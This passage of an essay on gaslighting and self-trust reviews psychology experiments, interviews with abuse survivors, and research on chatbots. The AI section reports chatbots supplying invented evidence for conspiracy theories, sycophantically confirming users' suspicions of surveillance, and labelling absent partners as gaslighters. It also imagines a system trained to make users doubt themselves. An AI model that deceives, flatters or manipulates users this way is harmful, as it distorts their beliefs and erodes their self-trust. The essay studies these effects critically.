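|---|---|---|
| Belief in faked actions | 5.93 | 2.63 |
| Memory of faked actions | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Belief in actions they had really done | 7.15 | 6.48 |
| Belief in actions nobody had shown them or asked them to do | 2.20 | 2.83 |

Dividing the average fall by the standard deviation of the changes gives large effect sizes, about 1.2 for belief in the faked actions and 0.8 for memory of them.

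The third row is more interesting for the philosophy. Participants' belief in actions they had really done also fell, by about 0.6 standard deviations, although nobody had disputed those actions. Their belief in the entirely new actions rose a little. This pattern would be expected if people who learn that some of their memories are fake become less sure of their memory in general. Spear's gaslighter relies on doubt spreading in this way, so that a victim who thinks they lost a brooch comes to think their mind is failing. But Clark and colleagues had no uncorrected comparison group, so four hours of ordinary forgetting might explain the pattern.

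In both experiments, the person denying the memory was a scientist who had made the video and could explain why a false memory would feel real, so it was reasonable to believe him. Simply contradicting someone seems to weaken their belief less. In a later experiment, 45 students performed some actions and only imagined or heard about others. A week later, whenever a student had correctly identified three performed actions, the researcher replied that the student had only imagined the third. Students still rated their belief at the top of a seven-point scale after 44% of these challenges. They rated it at the midpoint or lower after 23%, compared with about 7% for memories that nobody challenged. Ratings of remembering fell about as much as ratings of belief, so the two don't always diverge as they did for Mazzoni and colleagues.

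The students also differed a good deal. If ratings in between are left aside, 19 of the 45 stood by every challenged memory and 12 gave way on every one. Jones would predict that the 12 trusted their memories less to begin with, because people who distrust themselves see more reasons to revise. Researchers could test this by measuring self-trust before the first challenge.

Related experiments on memory conformity study how witnesses to the same event affect each other's reports. Clark and colleagues note that people who remember a detail are often far less likely to report it, even in private, after someone secretly working for the researchers has denied it. Politeness therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Mazzoni and colleagues describe the wider evidence as very mixed. Some researchers found it extremely difficult to get people to deny real events, and others failed completely.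 Perhaps it is easier to make people doubt a detail than a whole event. If so, Daniel might be more convincing if he admitted that he and Ruth talked on Sunday and denied only that he said yes.

Outside the laboratory, other people's denials often correct real mistakes. The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him as a small child, and learned 13 years later that his nanny had made the story up. In a survey of 1,593 students that Clark and colleagues cite, nearly a quarter had a memory of something they no longer believed had happened, most often because someone had told them it hadn't. Such memories may be rarer than this suggests, since asking directly encourages people to find one. In-Mind's *Can you nonbelieve it* describes a study in which researchers asked indirectly and got a figure of only 3% to 6%.

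Agreement has the opposite effect to denial. In *If you agree with me, it must be true*, Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff (2026) ran four experiments with 1,342 people making hiring decisions, and found that another person's agreement consolidated their impressions. This resembles Jones's seconding, but it concerns confidence in a particular impression, while Jones's claim is about the trust people build up in their own judgment over years.

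### What people say happened to them

The sociologist Paige Sweet thinks psychologists have paid too little attention to why some people can make others doubt themselves. In *The Sociology of Gaslighting* (2019), she argues that gaslighting does serious damage when the abuser can draw on inequalities outside the relationship. She recruited 43 women from domestic violence support groups in and around Chicago and interviewed them, typically for two to four hours, about their lives as a whole, their dealings with institutions, and whether their partners had made them feel crazy. All 43 described some gaslighting, and 40 said the abuser had called them crazy.

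Many of the tricks were small. Emily's husband stole her keys to keep her at home and then told her she had lost them "again". Ebony's partner took her money and said she was careless with it. Sweet argues that such accusations draw on a stereotype of women as irrational and emotional, so they sound plausible before the man has offered any evidence.

Abusers also used institutions that could have helped. When Margaret wanted to see a therapist about what she now thinks was postnatal depression, her husband threatened to prove she was "nuts" if she went. Liz's husband pretended to have cancer to make her stay. She was an undocumented immigrant and feared the authorities could trace her through the health system, so she was too isolated to find out he was lying. Susan called the police so often that they stopped believing her, and her boyfriend used this against her.

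In each case the woman lost access to somebody who could have checked the man's story. McLeod and Jones both hold that such outside checks protect self-trust. Several of Sweet's interviewees found the confusion so hard to bear that they preferred physical violence, and sometimes provoked it to avoid psychological manipulation. One of them, Maria S., also thought violence would confirm that the abuse was real, because it would be "more compatible with reality".

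Sweet's interviews are good evidence about the methods abusers use, but weaker evidence that those methods depend on inequality. She acknowledges that she couldn't compare women who had experienced gaslighting with women who hadn't, because all her interviewees had. She also interviewed no men, though she claims that women don't typically have the power to gaslight them. She began her question about feeling crazy by telling each woman that others had said yes, which may have encouraged agreement.

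Not all of the women lost trust in themselves. Jaylene insisted throughout her interview that she wasn't the crazy one. Rosa told her husband that he was the crazy one, although she sometimes felt confused. Sweet doesn't explain why some women kept more trust in themselves than others, and a test of McLeod's theory would need that explanation.

To indicate how common gaslighting is, Sweet cites a 2014 survey of 2,500 women who had called the National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States. In the survey, 73.8% thought a partner had deliberately done things to make them feel they were losing their minds, and just over half said a partner had threatened to report them to the authorities as crazy. Because all the women had sought help, these figures don't measure how common gaslighting is among couples in general. The women also could only infer what their partners had intended.

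*A qualitative analysis of gaslighting in romantic relationships* (Klein, Li and Wood, 2023) surveyed 65 people who said a partner had gaslit them, and asked them to describe what happened. The Jerusalem Post's *What is 'gaslighting' and how can you recognize it?* reports that the researchers found the participants on forums such as Reddit and Facebook, and that 48 were women and 14 were men. According to a summary by McGill University, the gaslighters mainly wanted to avoid blame for bad behaviour, such as an affair, or to control what their partners did.

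These motives are more ordinary than the one Abramson proposes, an inability to tolerate even the possibility of disagreement. A man who denies an affair may only want to get away with it, and may destroy his wife's confidence without intending to. But the researchers heard about the gaslighters' motives only from the people who were gaslit, who may have guessed wrong.

The targets reported three lasting effects: a diminished sense of self, more guardedness, and more mistrust of other people. The first is roughly what the philosophers would expect. The mistrust could make it harder to recover, since someone who mistrusts her friends will get little reassurance from their agreement. Nobody can say how much of this was due to gaslighting, because according to The Jerusalem Post it often came with four other kinds of abusive behaviour. Coming to see themselves as victims of gaslighting may also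 have changed how people remember their relationships.

### Gaslighting as learning

In 2025 Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz proposed a theory of how gaslighting changes its targets. McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025) explains that it rests on prediction error minimization, the idea that the mind keeps predicting what will happen and adjusts its expectations when it is wrong. Applied to a woman and her partner, the theory goes like this:

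1. She loves and trusts him, so she expects him to behave in certain ways.
2. He does something that violates her expectations, and she is surprised. The gap between what she expected and what happened is the prediction error.
3. To avoid more surprises, she has to change some part of her picture of the world.
4. He suggests that the surprise came from her poor grip on reality.
5. People depend on those close to them for their sense of themselves and of what is real, so she takes his suggestion seriously and thinks a little less of her own judgment.
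6. He repeats this until she has fully absorbed the idea that she can't tell what is going on.

Steps 4 and 5 matter most. From the surprise, she can tell only that she got something wrong, and she could equally conclude that he is a liar. Paula faced the same ambiguity over her brooch. In both cases, the woman's trust in her partner determines which conclusion she draws.

The theory also suggests why it matters how often other people confirm her judgment. In a much simplified version, her confidence starts at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time somebody denies what she thinks, it moves a fifth of the way towards 0, and each time somebody confirms it, her confidence moves a fifth of the way towards 1. After five denials in a row, her confidence is 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.29. If a friend confirms something she thinks after each denial, it ends at about 0.59. The figures are invented, but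 they show how an abuser could do more damage by keeping her friends away, without changing anything he says to her.

Klein hopes future research will validate the parts of the model. Researchers could start with step 5 by having either a close friend or a stranger deny the same harmless memories. If the theory is right, the friend's denials should lower people's confidence more than the stranger's. The experiments described above can't show this because the denials came from a researcher or a confederate.

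Klein also says that gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person, and that his model doesn't require the target to be especially vulnerable. He allows that a history of trauma or a certain attachment style might matter. *Workplace gaslighting*, a 2026 article on gaslighting in organisations, cites research linking greater susceptibility to neuroticism and difficulty tolerating uncertainty. These links are hard to interpret, since years with a gaslighter could make anybody anxious and uncertain. They don't contradict Klein, because some people can be more susceptible than others even if it could happen to anyone.

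Sweet disagrees with Klein more fundamentally. On Klein's model, trust is enough to make someone vulnerable, but Sweet thinks manipulation transforms a victim's life only when the abuser has social power. To decide between these views, researchers would need to study people who trust their partners equally but differ in power.

### Measuring gaslighting

Such a study would need to measure how much gaslighting someone has experienced, whether or not she calls it that. Several questionnaires now exist. Kukreja and Pandey (2023), in *Workplace gaslighting*, developed a 12-item questionnaire for relationships at work, using three samples totalling 679 employees. McLindon, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale*, asked 765 Australian women about 31 abusive behaviours. They name loss of self-belief as one of the lasting harms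 of psychological abuse, but their scale covers psychological abuse in general, not gaslighting specifically.

Another questionnaire asks people how acceptable they find ten gaslighting tactics. *Why are we willing to tolerate manipulation?* used a Chinese version, and people's answers to the ten items were very consistent with one another (Cronbach's α = 0.906, where 1 is the maximum). The study chose this questionnaire over direct questions about abuse, which people may not answer accurately. But someone can find gaslighting completely unacceptable and still be living with it, so the scores don't measure how much gaslighting people have experienced.

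Most research in the field doesn't use scales. *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence* (Adair, 2025) reviewed 97 publications, 63 of them empirical. Of those 63, 47 were purely qualitative and six were purely quantitative. Self-doubt or lost confidence came up as an outcome in 50 of the 97 publications, and disrupted memory in 33. These counts include some commentary on other people's research, and they don't measure how many victims experience each outcome.

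Adair's definition of gaslighting is also a problem. Like other researchers, she counts a tactic such as denying what happened as gaslighting only if it affects the victim, such as by causing self-doubt. This distinguishes gaslighting from mere disagreement. But if self-doubt is part of the definition, researchers learn nothing new by finding that people who have experienced gaslighting doubt themselves. Anyone testing the philosophers' causal claim should record denials separately from self-doubt, and include people who heard many denials but kept their confidence.

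Ideally, researchers would measure self-trust in new couples, follow them for several years while recording how often each partner falsely contradicts the other, and then measure self-trust again. This would show whether the false contradictions came before any loss of self-trust, although it wouldn't be a true experiment.

### How the philosophers' claims fare

The experiments support the claim, common to McLeod, Jones and Spear, that people revise their view of their own minds in response to others. The interviews make it plausible that these revisions can be much greater in a long relationship. Both findings are compatible with the causal version of the relational account. The constitutive version says that certain relations are part of what self-trust is, so experiments on what raises or lowers people's confidence could not establish it.

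Govier's claim that strong self-trust helps people resist insult and neglect remains untested. The students who stood by their memories resemble the people she describes, but nobody had measured their self-trust beforehand, and they faced an experimenter's mistake rather than an insult.

An interview by the psychologist Helen Hailes gives McLeod's theory some support. A survivor called Melody noticed that her husband was kind to everybody else and concluded that the fault must be hers. She was judging herself partly by other people's reactions, as McLeod says we do, and those reactions misled her because other people hadn't seen how he treated her. There is much less evidence about the medical settings McLeod wrote about. Only two of the 97 publications Adair reviewed dealt with obstetric violence, the mistreatment of women in pregnancy and childbirth. Adair searched only for work on gender-based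 violence, so she may have missed other research on medicine, but her review gives no support to McLeod's claim that dismissive doctors lower patients' self-trust.

Jones's loop between credibility and self-trust is harder to assess. The police believed Susan less each time she called, and she slowly came to accept her boyfriend's version of events. But they doubted her because she called repeatedly, not because she sounded hesitant. None of these studies tested whether self-doubt makes a speaker sound less credible to a fair listener, which is the step in the loop that most needs evidence.

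### Getting self-trust back

Hailes (2022), in *They're out to take away your sanity*, gives the most detailed account of recovery. She interviewed 15 survivors of partner violence who had left the relationship at least a year earlier, and used Spear's idea of epistemic self-trust to describe what they had lost. Most said they had regained some self-trust, but many, often the same people, still doubted themselves.

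Survivors regained self-trust in particular areas, as one would expect from Jones's account. Some trusted their memories again, and others their reading of a quarrel or their abilities as a cook or a mother. Melody stopped thinking of herself as forgetful once she realised that her husband had been hiding and rearranging things in the house. She was right to, because the evidence of her forgetfulness had come from an unreliable source. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a similar turning point in Klein's survey research, where recovery begins when the survivor sees that the relationship was abusive.

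For others, knowing the truth wasn't enough. Marilyn has recordings from her marriage and sometimes plays them to remind herself that the abuse happened. She compares the daily effort to managing an addiction. She also keeps a gadget for finding her keys, because losing them could bring on a panic attack. She resembles Jones's traveller, who believes her memory is good but keeps opening her bag. Her case supports Jones's view that evidence of competence doesn't by itself cure self-distrust, although the recordings seem to help her get through the day.

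Another survivor, Lashay, had a former partner who told her that their daughter disliked Lashay's new boyfriend. She was sure he was lying, but she rang her daughter anyway, and they laughed about it. "I know, but I still had to ask," she told her. This might be left-over doubt, but somebody with calibrated self-trust might also make a quick call to the one person who knew the answer. Fiona asks for other people's opinions more than she did before her relationship, and says it is because she trusts herself less. A questionnaire that only counted how often people check things with others would miss this difference.

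Friends and relatives probably help. Klein, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, says they seem to play a key role in both escape and recovery. That fits what Jones says about seconding, but people who recover well may also find it easier to keep their friends. Several of Hailes's survivors had had therapy or had read about abuse, and all had been away from the abuser for at least a year, so it is hard to tell which of these restored their confidence. Since none was still in the relationship, we also can't tell from the interviews how much self-trust someone like Ruth could regain while still living with Daniel.

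## AI systems and users' trust in their own judgment, 2023–2026

While she is still living with Daniel, Ruth might turn to a chatbot, which is available at midnight and won't repeat anything to his sister. It could affect her in three ways, but only the third is a loss of self-trust. It could change her belief that Daniel agreed to the lift by replying that people often imagine promises they were hoping for. She could start deferring to it, asking how to answer his messages and sending whatever it writes. Or she could lower her estimate of her own competence by coming to think that she is bad at remembering conversations.

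Each effect can occur without the others. A driver may follow the satnav through a strange city without doubting his sense of direction at home. Karen Jones counts readiness to defer as one mark of self-distrust, so deference is some evidence of it. But people also defer because they think highly of the adviser, and measuring how often they defer doesn't show which reason applies. Most research on chatbots measures beliefs or deference, so it provides less evidence about self-trust than it first seems to.

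### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost no safeguards. Average belief started at 55 on a 100-point scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

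The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate claims, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories.

One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected that evidence. Someone who goes through this might well conclude that she is easy to fool, which would be a loss of self-trust, but belief ratings can't show whether any participant drew that conclusion.

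The researchers did ask about trust in AI, which had risen in both groups before the correction, and slightly more among the people the model had misled (by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.37). Costello and colleagues suggest that these people rated the model more favourably because they had picked theories they already found partly credible, so arguments for those theories also affirmed their judgment. If so, a chatbot can deceive people while raising their opinion of their own judgment.

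### Deferring to an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the psychologist Cameron Jones (not Karen Jones), Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much students deferred to an AI assistant. The students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer in one group and for the wrong answer in another. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

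The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question. The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, some of whom had an assistant that was right half the time. The last two rows come from an experiment with 420 students, in which the assistant argued for a wrong answer to students who were, on average, 95% confident in the right one.

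| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confidently right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confidently right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% isn't statistically significant. With feedback, the students learned to discount a bad assistant, though not completely. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't detectably change how many people the assistant persuaded on the fifth question. This matters for Ruth because nobody will tell her the right answer about Sunday.

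In the first experiment, the students' confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy didn't improve. They had become confident of an answer they got from the assistant, so the table doesn't establish that they distrusted themselves. They were also poor at these questions, which the researchers had chosen to be hard. In the second experiment they got 49% right, about what guessing would achieve, although their average confidence was 64%. So they trusted themselves too much at the start. Their mistake was relying on this assistant, since deferring to a reliable one would have improved their scores. To find out whether the assistant had damaged their self-trust, the researchers would have had to ask something else, such as how many of the next ten questions they expected to get right alone.

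### What people write to Claude

Experiments with students can't show how often anything like this happens in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who work at Anthropic, and their colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate whether each conversation could give the user a distorted picture of reality, whether the user was handing over moral judgments, and whether the user was handing over decisions or actions that ought to express the user's own values.

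About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard the last two figures as lower bounds, since people who regret taking advice seldom return to the chat to say so. The severity ratings are rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that people would rate moderate could easily be rated severe.

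The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development. When the problem was distorted belief, the most common topic was what another person was thinking or feeling. In some conversations, Claude had heard only the user's side but told them that their partner was "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" them.

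A distorted belief is a changed belief, and handing over judgments or actions is deference. Sharma and colleagues say they are concerned with outcomes rather than people's capacities, and that deferring is not in itself a problem. Their separate rating for reliance and dependency comes closest to self-trust, because they think these can be a sign of "diminished trust in one's own judgment". The users in these conversations asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. But a single conversation can't show whether Claude made someone like this, since Ruth might write the same things on her first evening with a chatbot, after three years with Daniel.

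Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The summaries illustrate this regret with the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". A model wrote the summaries, so the exact wording is weak evidence. Still, someone who thinks this had an intuition, deferred to the draft instead, and now trusts the intuition more than the draft. Her self-trust may be stronger as a result.

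### Asking people about themselves

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people, all under 30, eleven pairs of chatbot replies and interviewed them about each pair. One reply in each pair was neutral and the other was manipulative. The participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons. Shi and colleagues say that a few people missed it because they trusted the AI uncritically or doubted their own judgment.

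The quotations mostly support the first of these explanations. One woman, reading a reply that flattered the user about their IQ, said she would assume that the AI was right and that she was in the top 1–2%. She trusted the system, and her opinion of herself went up. Another took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact". A man gave a better example of possible self-doubt. He said that a chatbot's personal question had crossed a line and made him uncomfortable, but he still wouldn't call it manipulative. He may have been discounting his own reaction, or he may just have thought the question was rude. If these people did doubt themselves, the doubt was there before the manipulation and made it harder to see, so the interviews don't show that chatbots cause self-doubt.

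Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people directly how confident they were in themselves. Their 200 American participants planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. People with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI were more likely to ask. In a second experiment, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive the advice or not, and those who received it ended up more confident in the AI and in themselves.

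The researchers had removed one important step from each AI plan. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the gap, so their extra confidence didn't show that they were checking the advice well. It is also unclear what they were confident about. The question was "How confident were you in planning this event?", and someone who had just copied a good plan could answer "very" without thinking that she would manage alone.

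*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed. The system didn't have to say anything about the participants to produce this effect, which could persist after they stopped using it. For most participants, confidence came to match accuracy less closely. This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can alter self-trust itself, because participants made the later judgments without it.

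Such an effect could lower confidence as well as raise it, if the system sounded unsure. But *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of this research, describes AI help as generally inflating confidence. People perform better with it, but their estimates of their own competence don't track their performance, and weak and strong performers rate themselves more alike.

When researchers have asked people about themselves, AI advice has mostly made them more confident. But none of these assistants repeatedly contradicted someone about things she remembered, as Daniel does. Researchers could test the effect of such contradiction by repeating the memory experiments of Mazzoni and colleagues with a chatbot issuing the denials, then asking participants how good they think their memories are.

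### Agreement that inflates self-trust

A chatbot is more likely to agree with Ruth than to contradict her. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models towards the replies people rate highly, and people like agreement. The danger is the opposite of gaslighting, because sycophancy confirms people's judgments without good reason.

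Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

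Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined they were the person in the wrong in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Across the three experiments, people who got the sycophantic replies rated themselves 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again.

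These experiments measured a belief about one quarrel and trust in the AI, not whether people had become surer of their moral judgment in general. They also compared a chatbot that agreed with people to one that didn't, so part of the gap may be due to the second chatbot making people less sure of themselves, perhaps rightly. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may help explain the effect. If Ruth asked such a chatbot about Daniel, it might never mention the possibility that he had honestly forgotten.

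*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which even a perfectly rational user spirals into a false belief. A simple calculation shows how repeated agreement could build up into certainty. Suppose a man gives his theory about a hidden pattern in share prices a probability of 0.1. He assumes that the chatbot is four times as likely to endorse a true theory as a false one, so he multiplies the odds by four after each endorsement. After three endorsements he is at 0.88, and after five at 0.99. But if the chatbot endorses whatever he suggests, its replies are not evidence and he should still be at 0.1. His reasoning is sound, as Paula's was, but he is wrong about where the evidence comes from.

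UNU reports that two obvious remedies are only partly effective in the model. A chatbot restricted to true statements can still choose the ones that suit the user. The experiments by Costello and colleagues are consistent with this: GPT-4o still slightly raised belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to be accurate. Warning the user helps but doesn't remove the danger, because the replies contain some real information along with the flattery. But UNU goes too far in calling the spiral "structurally guaranteed". A rational user who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies would sometimes be misled by chance, but she wouldn't drift towards false beliefs on average.

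In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2026) argues that someone who routinely uses a chatbot to think, remember and tell the story of his life can build a delusion together with it. She thinks the usual talk of AI systems hallucinating *at* people misses such cases. One of her examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot companion encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. On her account, a chatbot stores and organises thoughts, as a notebook does, but also responds like another person who shares the user's view of things. It can therefore affirm a mistake that a notebook would only preserve.

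Sharma and colleagues found conversations that fit this description. Users who suspected they were being watched cited technical glitches and coincidences, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the suspicions grew over dozens of exchanges. Many of these users kept asking whether they were crazy. They were growing more confident in the conspiracy, but perhaps not in their own ability to judge it, since they needed reassurance so often. The praise of Allen's supervisor similarly kept an insecure employee dependent on him. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore make someone too sure of her conclusions and leave her unable to rely on her own judgment without it.

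### Whether a chatbot can gaslight

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot on Monday that Daniel has agreed to drive on Thursday. On Wednesday, the chatbot tells her that she said only that he might drive, and that she seems to be confusing two conversations. Has it gaslit her, even though it has no view about her and gains nothing if she doubts herself?

Some definitions of gaslighting, such as those of Abramson, Spear and Bagnoli, require an aim, so under them an AI system without one cannot gaslight a user. Shi and colleagues similarly decline to ascribe intent to chatbots, and locate manipulation in the design and training that shaped their replies. Many philosophers also doubt that these systems mean anything by what they produce. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative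 intentions as people do.

If that denial is correct, a chatbot can't gaslight anyone under Kirk-Giannini's definition, which requires the gaslighter to communicate a claim intentionally. The chatbot would, however, automatically meet another of his conditions, that the gaslighter not believe the claim correctly and with justification, because it would have no beliefs. Podosky's definition is easier to satisfy. It requires only that words be apt, in a setting of systematic injustice, to make the hearer doubt her ability to interpret things, and a chatbot's words could meet that requirement.

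There is a better argument that an AI system could have a gaslighter's aim. Abramson allows that this aim may be unconscious, so we have to infer it from what the gaslighter does. Marchal and colleagues propose judging AI systems in much the same way, by what they do and how it affects people, whatever may be going on inside them. Suppose that training rewarded a system whenever a complaint ended, and that complaints ended fastest when users decided the mistake was theirs. The system might learn to suggest that users were confused. If it also changed tactics when one suggestion failed, and kept going until the user gave up, it would be behaving as Gregory does. It would then be hard to explain why only Gregory's behaviour shows an aim.

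Such a system is possible, but none of the studies above found one. The chatbot that misreports Ruth's message is making an error, and unlike Daniel, it leaves a transcript she can check. If the term "gaslighting" is best kept for people who aim to stop someone trusting herself, it should be applied to AI systems only if there is evidence of the same persistence and flexibility.

People can use a chatbot to gaslight each other. Cameron Jones's team instructed theirs to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could, but the students had consented to some deception and received a full explanation afterwards. A husband could give similar instructions without asking anybody. The aim would then be his, and the chatbot would be his tool.

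### Whether its agreement counts

If a chatbot can erode self-trust, perhaps it can also build it, as friends do. Seconding, as Karen Jones describes it, is partly evidence, because the father at the duck pond would have said six if he had counted six. A chatbot can second some conclusions in this way. If Leila uploads her accounts and it adds them up correctly, its total supports hers just as the father's count supports his daughter's. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't second anything, because it would have agreed whatever the user concluded. No chatbot can second Ruth's memory of Sunday, because it wasn't in the kitchen and can only tell her whether her story is consistent.

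Recognising someone's judgment takes more than checking it correctly. The judgment also has to matter to whoever recognises it, and it is doubtful that anyone's judgment matters to a chatbot. A chatbot has no plans that depend on the user being right, and it loses nothing by crediting her. Most chatbots would credit Daniel just as readily. A user who feels recognised by a chatbot, which is not even a friend, may be in the same position as the woman whose friends have secretly agreed to humour her.

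A defender can say that this standard is too high. When a user points out an error and the system revises its answer because her argument was good, her judgment has made a difference. In Jones's example, the nurse's judgment makes no such difference to the consultant. For someone ignored by everyone at home, this might be the first time in years that giving a reason has changed anything. On the causal version of the relational account, all that matters is whether such treatment produces and sustains self-trust.

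In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants read identical AI-written replies, but half believed that another person had written them. The label did not significantly change how much sycophantic replies convinced people that they were in the right. So agreement from a machine may convince people about as well as agreement from a stranger, which supports the defender on the causal version. But it doesn't show that people who get such agreement have been recognised, since the secretly humoured woman feels the same as a woman with honest friends.

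Perhaps a chatbot can give someone valuable evidence about their own thinking, but not credibility with other people. Ruth could ask it what signs would distinguish a forgetful partner from a dishonest one, and then look for them. She shouldn't assume from its sympathy that anyone else will believe her.

### When losing confidence is correct

Some people should trust their own judgment less after seeing what an AI system can do. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study, published that month in *Science*, comparing its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with general physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and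 47%. A physician who becomes less confident about rare diseases after reading this is better calibrated and has lost no self-trust that she should have kept.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers the view that a system with a better record should replace the physician's own reasons. The argument is that she will be right less often if she mixes her judgment with the system's than if she just follows it. With Microsoft's figures for hard cases, and assuming that the two make mistakes independently, the system would be right and the physician wrong in 0.83 × 0.64, or about 53% of cases, and the reverse would hold in 0.17 × 0.36, or about 6%. If she can't tell which cases are in the 6%, she does best to defer every time.

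Lange objects that she sometimes can tell. The system's verdict should be one strong reason among her others. By default she defers, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area where people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
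4. She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The first already limits the conclusions that Microsoft's figures can support, since they come from simulated cases rather than a hospital ward. The fourth covers the case of a physician who knows that her patient is hiding how much he drinks.

To defer well in one domain, the physician has to trust herself enough to notice when to stop, because all four conditions depend on her own judgment. She has to judge that this case is unusual, that the errors form a pattern, or that her own information is new. A physician who had lost confidence in all her judgments would never invoke the conditions, and her deference would protect nobody from the system's mistakes. Lange worries that AI systems make this worse because they don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might prompt someone to question them. In experiments by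 Colombatto and colleagues, the people who relied on the AI's plan were the ones who tended to miss the step it lacked.

Lowering someone's confidence can also wrong her, most plainly when the cause has nothing to do with her competence. If a system is set to question every diagnosis a physician makes, good or bad, her new doubts have no more basis than those of McLeod's uneducated patient. The loss of confidence can also extend beyond what the evidence supports. A record of 36% on rare diseases is no reason for a physician to doubt that she can tell when a frightened patient wants her to stop talking. It also gives the patient no reason to trust a machine over himself on whether six more months of life would be worth the treatment.

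Manipulating someone into losing confidence can wrong her even if her new opinion of herself is accurate. Suppose a company wants hospitals to renew their subscriptions, so it shows physicians only their own mistakes and hides the system's. A mediocre physician ends up with a roughly accurate opinion of herself. In McLeod's terms, her self-distrust is well grounded but unjustified, and the company has still manipulated her. If the company also designs the software so that she never makes a first diagnosis of her own, she will lose the practice that could have improved her. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill needn't matter, as when sailors with GPS forget how to steer by the stars. It matters more when the physician needs the skill to tell whether the system is working.

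### The European rule on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems, and it might seem to cover a company like this. It applies when four things are true together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
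- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to prove a company set out to distort anyone's behaviour. To that extent the Article is closer to Kirk-Giannini than to Abramson. But the techniques themselves must still be "purposefully" manipulative, unless they are subliminal or, depending on how courts read the phrase, merely deceptive. It is therefore doubtful that the Article covers sycophancy that emerged from training on users' ratings, at least until the developer knows about it and leaves it in because it keeps people coming back. Shi and colleagues, whose definition includes manipulation that nobody designed, complain that policy frameworks such as the Act address manipulation only in broad terms and don't catalogue the conversational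 forms it takes.

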